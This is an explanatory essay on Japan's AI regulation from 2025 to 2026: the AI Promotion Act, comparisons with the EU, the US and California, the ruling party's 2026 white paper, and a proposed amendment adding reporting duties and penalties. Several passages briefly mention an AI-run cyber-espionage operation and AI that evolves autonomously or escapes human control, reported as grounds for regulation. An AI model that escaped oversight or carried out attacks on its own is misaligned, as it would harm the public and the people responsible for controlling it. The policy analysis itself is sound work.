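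The EU was applying its binding rules at about the same time. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models on 2 August, a month before the last parts of Japan's Act. However, European leaders had begun to worry about the burden of regulation. Habuka cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and the Commission's promises to make regulation simpler and lighter.

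The main result so far has been delay. Duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the system of fines all remain. A Japanese company selling hiring software in Europe so has more time to prepare, but it still faces duties there that it does not face at home.

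The United States moved much further away from binding rules. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its reporting duty for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Three days later he ordered a review of the policies made under it. In December 2025 he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome.

This made Taira's position look more ordinary. But in September 2025 California had adopted a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all based in California, now have binding duties there and in the EU that resemble parts of the abandoned Japanese draft.

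Japan gets some benefit from the EU and California rules without imposing similar duties itself, because people in Japan use the same models that companies test to meet those rules. The foreign rules also weaken the claim that such duties in Japan would drive these companies away, as they would already be doing much of the work. But the incident reports go to foreign authorities first, as the drafters of the 2024 proposal had feared.

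### Criticisms of the law and the replies

The most serious criticism is that voluntary rules could restrain only the companies that were already careful. In November 2025 a member of a government panel on AI and intellectual property feared that domestic firms would be pressured to follow transparency guidelines while the largest platforms ignored them or explained away their failure to comply. One suggestion at the meeting was to combine the guidelines with changes to copyright law requiring AI companies to respect paywalls and the files websites use to tell automated programs not to copy their content.

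Habuka, who broadly supports the government's approach, saw a related danger that when the government collects information, companies that disclose problems may be criticized while those that refuse to cooperate escape scrutiny. He therefore wanted the government to use the information mainly to find good practices, and to limit who sees the sensitive parts. That might persuade more companies to take part, but it would not compel any that refuse.

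The government's defenders can reply that Japan already has penalties for AI misuse. The panels listed real cases in which existing criminal law had covered a pornographic deepfake of a celebrity, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud involving an AI-generated woman. This reply works well for people who commit crimes with AI but less well for developers, whose carelessness may make such crimes easier without breaking any of those laws.

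The Sora 2 case offers some support for both light-touch and binding regulation. OpenAI responded to Japanese complaints within days, without an order or a fine. But Japan is a large market with valuable characters and well-organised publishers, and Altman had to consider public opinion. A small foreign developer might ignore the same letter, and victims of a less publicised harm might not have a minister to argue for them on television.

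The Act also gives individuals no right to an explanation, a correction or compensation. In December 2024, a member of the government's panels pointed out that under the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it. The member doubted that Japanese employers who used AI in hiring complied, even though Japan had helped to lead the work on those principles. The member mainly proposed that ministries enforce existing laws first, then legislate if they found gaps.

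People can also sue under ordinary civil law, but they may struggle to prove how an AI system reached its decision or which company was at fault. By September 2025 the government had started a study group on civil liability for the use of AI, according to a Digital Agency briefing. This was a sensible step, but it did not yet help someone who had lost a job offer because of faulty software.

### Investment and adoption

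There is no good evidence that Japan's light rules have raised investment or adoption. According to the government's outline of the bill, Japan ranked 12th in the world for private AI investment in 2023, after years of relying on soft law. It had about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. The large American data centre projects came later, and nobody has isolated the effect of regulation on them.

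Shoji Watanabe, a Cabinet Office official who worked on AI policy, discussed the causes of the lag in slides from September 2025 that include his personal views. For AI development, he listed too little investment, a shortage of skilled people, poor choices about what to fund, weak systems thinking, language, a lack of training data and Japanese caution. For adoption, his reasons included uncertainty about the benefits, fear of malfunctions and a shortage of IT staff in the organisations that would use AI. He did not list strict regulation as a cause. If he is right, a light law avoids adding another obstacle but does not remove the main ones.

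The Japanese Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) includes a forecast that AI-related investment, such as spending on data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Demand for AI is also rising quickly in countries with strict rules, so even if the forecast proves accurate, only a comparison with similar countries could show that Japan's law had helped.

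## Support for penalties and global rules, 2026

Taira left the cabinet when Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba as prime minister in October 2025, and returned to AI policy work inside the party. The WebX conference lists him as chair of the LDP's AI and Web3 subcommittee. The listing is slightly weak evidence for a party post, but it fits with Taira's own website, which carries the subcommittee's main publication of the year, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), dated 19 May.

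The subcommittee has taken over the white papers from Taira's project team. The 2026 edition was part of a wider party package, Digital Nippon 2026. MLex's headline, *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*, summarizes it fairly well. For the first time since 2024, the subcommittee asked the government to consider penalties, and six months later the government proposed a law that went further.

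### The May 2026 white paper

Most of the paper, which the Liberal Democratic Party also issued in English as *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), is again about growth. It covers robots, data centres, defence, schools and a plan to train 3,000 advanced AI researchers in five years. The subcommittee described "the world's most AI-friendly society" as the banner of the past three years and proposed a new national goal of turning Japan into an "AI-driven nation".

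The party lists 26 meetings on digital policy from October 2025 to April 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, attended in October, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, attended in March. Groups representing copyright holders and people worried about AI imitations of voices also attended. No consumer organisation attended, as in 2023 and 2024.

The chapter on regulation begins by rejecting the usual question. The subcommittee wrote that the era of discussing AI policy only as "more vs less regulation" was ending, and that Japan should instead design trust. This means making people confident enough to use AI while leaving companies free to try new things. It divided the work into three pillars:

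- **Rules.** The government should keep using guidelines but also update statutes quickly.
- **Technical checks.** Experts should test and audit models, keep records that let them trace what a system did, and build in limits on its behaviour.
- **User literacy.** Companies, officials and the public should understand what AI can do and how it can fail or defraud them.

The second pillar is probably the most useful, because a government needs to be able to evaluate a model to judge what its developer says about it. The subcommittee wanted AISI to match its British counterpart, with more staff and salaries high enough to attract technical experts from Japan and abroad. For the third pillar, it proposed better public advice desks for people harmed by AI, and asked ministries to ensure companies handle complaints properly. This partly answers the criticism that the AI Promotion Act does nothing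 for victims, although advice is much weaker than a right to compensation.

The choice between light-touch and binding regulation remains, even though regulation alone cannot make AI safe. A penalty for ignoring the government is more regulation, whatever it is called, and the subcommittee's main recommendations on the law all point towards more regulation.

#### Legislating before the harm

Japanese lawmakers normally start work on a law once there are "legislative facts", meaning evidence of a problem that needs legislation. For AI, that can mean waiting for a serious accident. The subcommittee wrote that this approach "must be fundamentally reconsidered" because the technology was changing quickly, and that the legislature should continuously review hard law and update it before harm occurs.

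In 2024, Taira's team had cited the rapid change in AI as a reason for guidelines, but his subcommittee now cited it as a reason to legislate early.

There are also good reasons for the traditional caution. Waiting for evidence protects people from laws against dangers that never arise, and a statute is hard to revise as quickly as the subcommittee had in mind. The AI Promotion Act took about nine months from the study group's first meeting to the final vote, which was fast for a new law but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

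The subcommittee gave three main reasons for urgency. One was the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. An agent that makes a mistake can do more than give a wrong answer, as a chatbot might, because it can place the wrong order or sign the wrong contract. The subcommittee expected malfunctions to affect people's lives, property and even national security.

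Cyberattacks were another concern. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had blocked what it called the first large-scale cyber-espionage operation in which AI carried out most of the attack by itself. In April 2026 it emerged that the company's Mythos model could find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software, and Anthropic withheld it from general release. The subcommittee wanted the government's cybersecurity office to start checking official systems and critical infrastructure at once, without waiting for a new cyber defence law to take effect.

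In both examples, a company voluntarily disclosed a danger, which is how soft law is supposed to work. But Japan relied heavily on what one American company decided to publish, and a less open developer might have said nothing.

The third reason follows from Japan's industrial strategy. The party wants Japanese companies to focus on robots and industry-specific AI, often using models from elsewhere. If the underlying model is unsafe, so is every product that depends on it, and the Japanese manufacturer may have no way to find out.

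#### Penalties for ignoring a request

The subcommittee therefore asked the Cabinet Office to examine more effective measures, "including penalties", against bad-faith operators that do not comply with requests under Article 16, the Act's provision for inquiries and guidance. It argued that Japan must not be worse informed in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broad legal powers over AI. The volunteers who drafted the 2024 basic law had made almost the same point. One of them, Naoto Ikegai, was also in the 2026 working group.

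The subcommittee's request was cautious. It asked for study, limited to operators acting in bad faith, and wanted officials to actively use the existing Article 16 in the meantime. For example, it suggested that they ask providers of AI services that often produce copyright-infringing content to explain their precautions and training data. It asked only that the government keep examining whether to require regular safety reports from operators of AI that is especially important to society.

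The subcommittee also wrote that the 2024 draft had become "the foundation" of the AI Promotion Act. This overstates the draft's influence, as the Act includes neither the draft's compulsory reports nor its penalties. The subcommittee was in effect asking for part of what the Act had left out.

### The June 2026 keynote

On 12 June Taira gave a keynote at a conference that the Boston Global Forum, an American think tank, held during the Interop technology fair near Tokyo. The forum's summary, *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), does not make clear whether some of its slogans are Taira's, so it is a better guide to his arguments than to his wording.

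According to the summary, Taira said that Japan had deliberately avoided the EU's stricter approach to be the world's most AI-friendly nation. He also said that major technology companies were putting six to seven trillion yen into AI data centres in Japan. The summary does not break this figure down by company or year, so it is hard to tell announced plans from money already spent. The figure is plausible, since Amazon's earlier promise alone would account for about a third of the total.

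He then named four risks that no country can manage alone:

1. cyberattacks;
2. biological weapons;
3. AI systems that evolve autonomously;
4. loss of human control over AI.

The last two go well beyond his team's concerns in 2023, when the worst dangers it listed came from people misusing AI. They also fall in the area where the government's panels had found no relevant Japanese law.

Taira warned that tightening rules only in the West would create imbalance rather than safety. He wanted international governance of AI modelled on how the world learned to manage nuclear weapons, and insisted that China take part.

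The nuclear comparison is useful but imperfect, because inspectors can look for enrichment plants and account for uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them onto ordinary drives. Data centres big enough to train the most powerful models are easier to find, so an agreement might start there. The history also gives limited support to Taira's condition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and was worth having in the 22 years before China joined in 1992, which suggests countries can start without China and keep trying to bring it in.

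Taira pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process as Japan's contribution. It is a natural place to start, but it is voluntary and began in the G7, which does not include China. In its white paper, his subcommittee proposed that Japan host a global AI summit in fiscal year 2028 and lead talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain them in an emergency.

The warning about imbalance, which seems to be an argument against new rules in Japan, applies much more to limits on what companies may develop than to the penalties in the white paper. A duty to answer the Japanese government's questions would not slow a Japanese laboratory much, and it could cover a Chinese company with users in Japan as easily as an American one.

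### The government's proposed amendment

The government began work on an amendment in the autumn. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October, heard from six companies on 11 November and produced a draft outline on 18 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that on 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, addressed the working group that day. He had been secretary-general of Taira's AI project team.

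The fullest account is of the 18 November draft, from the online newspaper 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The working group began by defending the existing approach. It wrote that regulating AI development or use as such would not be appropriate, that Japan had no need to change its basic policy of promoting AI, and that existing laws and guidelines should still deal with most risks. It then proposed five additions to the law:

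- a duty to take measures against AI risks;
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the government to demand reports;
- powers to recommend safety measures and to order them;
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order;
- a larger role for AISI.

The penalties would be "indirect". A company would not commit an offence simply by having poor safety measures, but it could face a penalty if it then defied the government. The draft is not entirely consistent about what would trigger a penalty. In one place, the working group wrote of penalising companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report, and in another, those that breach the reporting duty or an order. The bill will have to settle this, because a recommendation backed by a penalty is hardly different from an order.

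The law would apply to providers of AI capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm. The working group had in mind cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. The group set no technical threshold. A foreign service would be covered if people in Japan used it to "a certain degree", which the group did not define. Services with a narrow purpose and low risk might be exempt, and the group was wary of putting the same duties on companies that only build a regulated model into their own products.

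**Why the government changed its mind.** The working group cited the duties that the EU and California already imposed, and growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and unexpected AI behaviour. It also disclosed that some companies had refused to cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. It did not name the companies or say what the inquiries were about, so it is impossible to judge how serious the refusals were. Still, the refusals are the most direct evidence so far against relying on voluntary cooperation. In early 2025 the government's panels had expected companies to take even a law without penalties seriously, but some companies refused to cooperate within about a year of the Act taking full effect.

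The companies that gave evidence were less hostile to binding rules than one would expect from the investment argument. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, including compulsory incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google wanted to avoid rigid rules and any duties before a service launches, and thought incident reports should mainly cover serious harm that had actually happened in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, worried that companies in Japan would carry most of the burden if the law did not cover foreign services.

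All three had commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic already has to meet similar rules in California and the EU, and it asked that one evaluation and one report count in several countries, which would keep its extra costs low. Even so, the argument that penalties will drive AI companies out of Japan is weaker when one of the companies most likely to face them has asked for binding rules.

By 27 November the emphasis was on security. According to Jiji Press, the outline would require providers of advanced AI to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese site IT之家, said one reason for the change was AI that behaves unexpectedly and escapes control.

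The size of the penalties is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* on the technology news site Paktechstan, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison and on-site inspections. The 18 November draft gave no amounts, so these should be treated as provisional. If they are right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's and far lower than the EU's.

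As Kyodo News had reported earlier in the month, the government planned to settle the overall reform by the end of 2026 and then submit a bill to the Diet.

The proposal goes beyond what Taira's subcommittee requested in May, which was for officials to examine a penalty for ignoring requests and keep considering safety reports. The government now proposes a legal duty to make advanced AI safe, compulsory reports of serious harm, and government orders. In those respects the proposal is closer to the 2024 draft basic law, though it omits that draft's detailed list of duties and would select companies by how dangerous their AI could be rather than by the scale of their models.

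### A provider that refuses to answer

Suppose thousands of Japanese firms use an AI agent from an American company to pay their suppliers. The agent responds to an error message by sending the same payments repeatedly, and several regional banks suspend transfers for a day. The Cabinet Office asks for the agent's logs, its safety tests and an explanation of what the company has fixed, but the company replies that all of this is a trade secret.

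| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to report the incident unprompted? | No | Yes, if the harm counts as serious |
| What can officials do to get the logs? | Ask, under Article 16 | Demand a report |
| What if the company refuses? | More guidance, and perhaps a public warning | A penalty |
| What if its safety measures look poor? | Advice | A recommendation, then an order |
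| What if it still does nothing? | No further step under the Act | A penalty for defying the order |

Under the 2025 law, officials would have to investigate by other means. The financial regulator could question the banks, and the police could investigate if they suspected a crime, but neither would necessarily learn why the agent behaved as it did. If the same agent was about to fail elsewhere, the delay in finding out could matter a great deal.

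Under the amendment, the company would have a legal reason to answer. The working group wanted officials to take care with trade secrets, but it would make little sense for secrecy to excuse a refusal altogether. The threat of penalties may not be enough, since a large company might prefer a fine of 100 million yen to revealing an embarrassing mistake. A possible prison sentence, if the bill includes it, would probably worry the managers of its Tokyo office more than the fine would worry its headquarters.

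The result also depends on who supplies the agent. If a Japanese accounting firm had built it on the American company's model, the model's developer would have the main duties, but the accounting firm might hold the logs. The working group is understandably reluctant to burden such firms, since many are small and cannot inspect the model they use. But unless the government can at least demand information from them, it could still fail to get an explanation.

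### Removing rules that hinder AI

While preparing penalties for a few powerful systems, the government was also trying to remove rules that stop people from using AI. Its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has begun discussing obstacles to AI and self-driving vehicles and aims to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Takaichi asked the council to focus on "creating an environment in which companies can take on new challenges". Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December, in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, that the government wants to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules for this purpose.

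Taira's subcommittee had also proposed, in the white paper that raised the idea of penalties, a commission at the Digital Agency to review laws, guidelines and working practices across all ministries, because many of them assume that a human applies, checks, decides and takes responsibility. On 24 November a new expert panel met at the agency to discuss two such problems, 日本時事新聞 reported. One is how much of the work legally reserved for licensed professionals AI may do. The other is who is liable for a contract made by an AI agent, for example if it places an order that exceeds its user's budget. The panel intended to set out its basic approach by the end of the year.

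The Diet had already revised Japan's privacy rules on 10 July, making it easier to use personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

The two efforts are compatible. A rule that requires a person to do a routine check can be obsolete even if the developer of a frontier model needs closer supervision. But the efforts depend on each other more than the separate panels might suggest. As Japan allows AI to do more work without a human, a faulty model can cause more harm, and the government needs to know more about it. Finishing the deregulation by mid-2027 would therefore be risky if the amendment were still waiting in the Diet.

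Guidelines will still cover most companies. On 30 October the internal affairs ministry began revising the AI Guidelines for Business to deal with agents and robots, as described in 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). The new version, due in March 2027, would advise companies to give an agent only the access it needs and to make sure they can stop it when something goes wrong. In the payments example, following that advice might have limited the damage to a few duplicate transfers.
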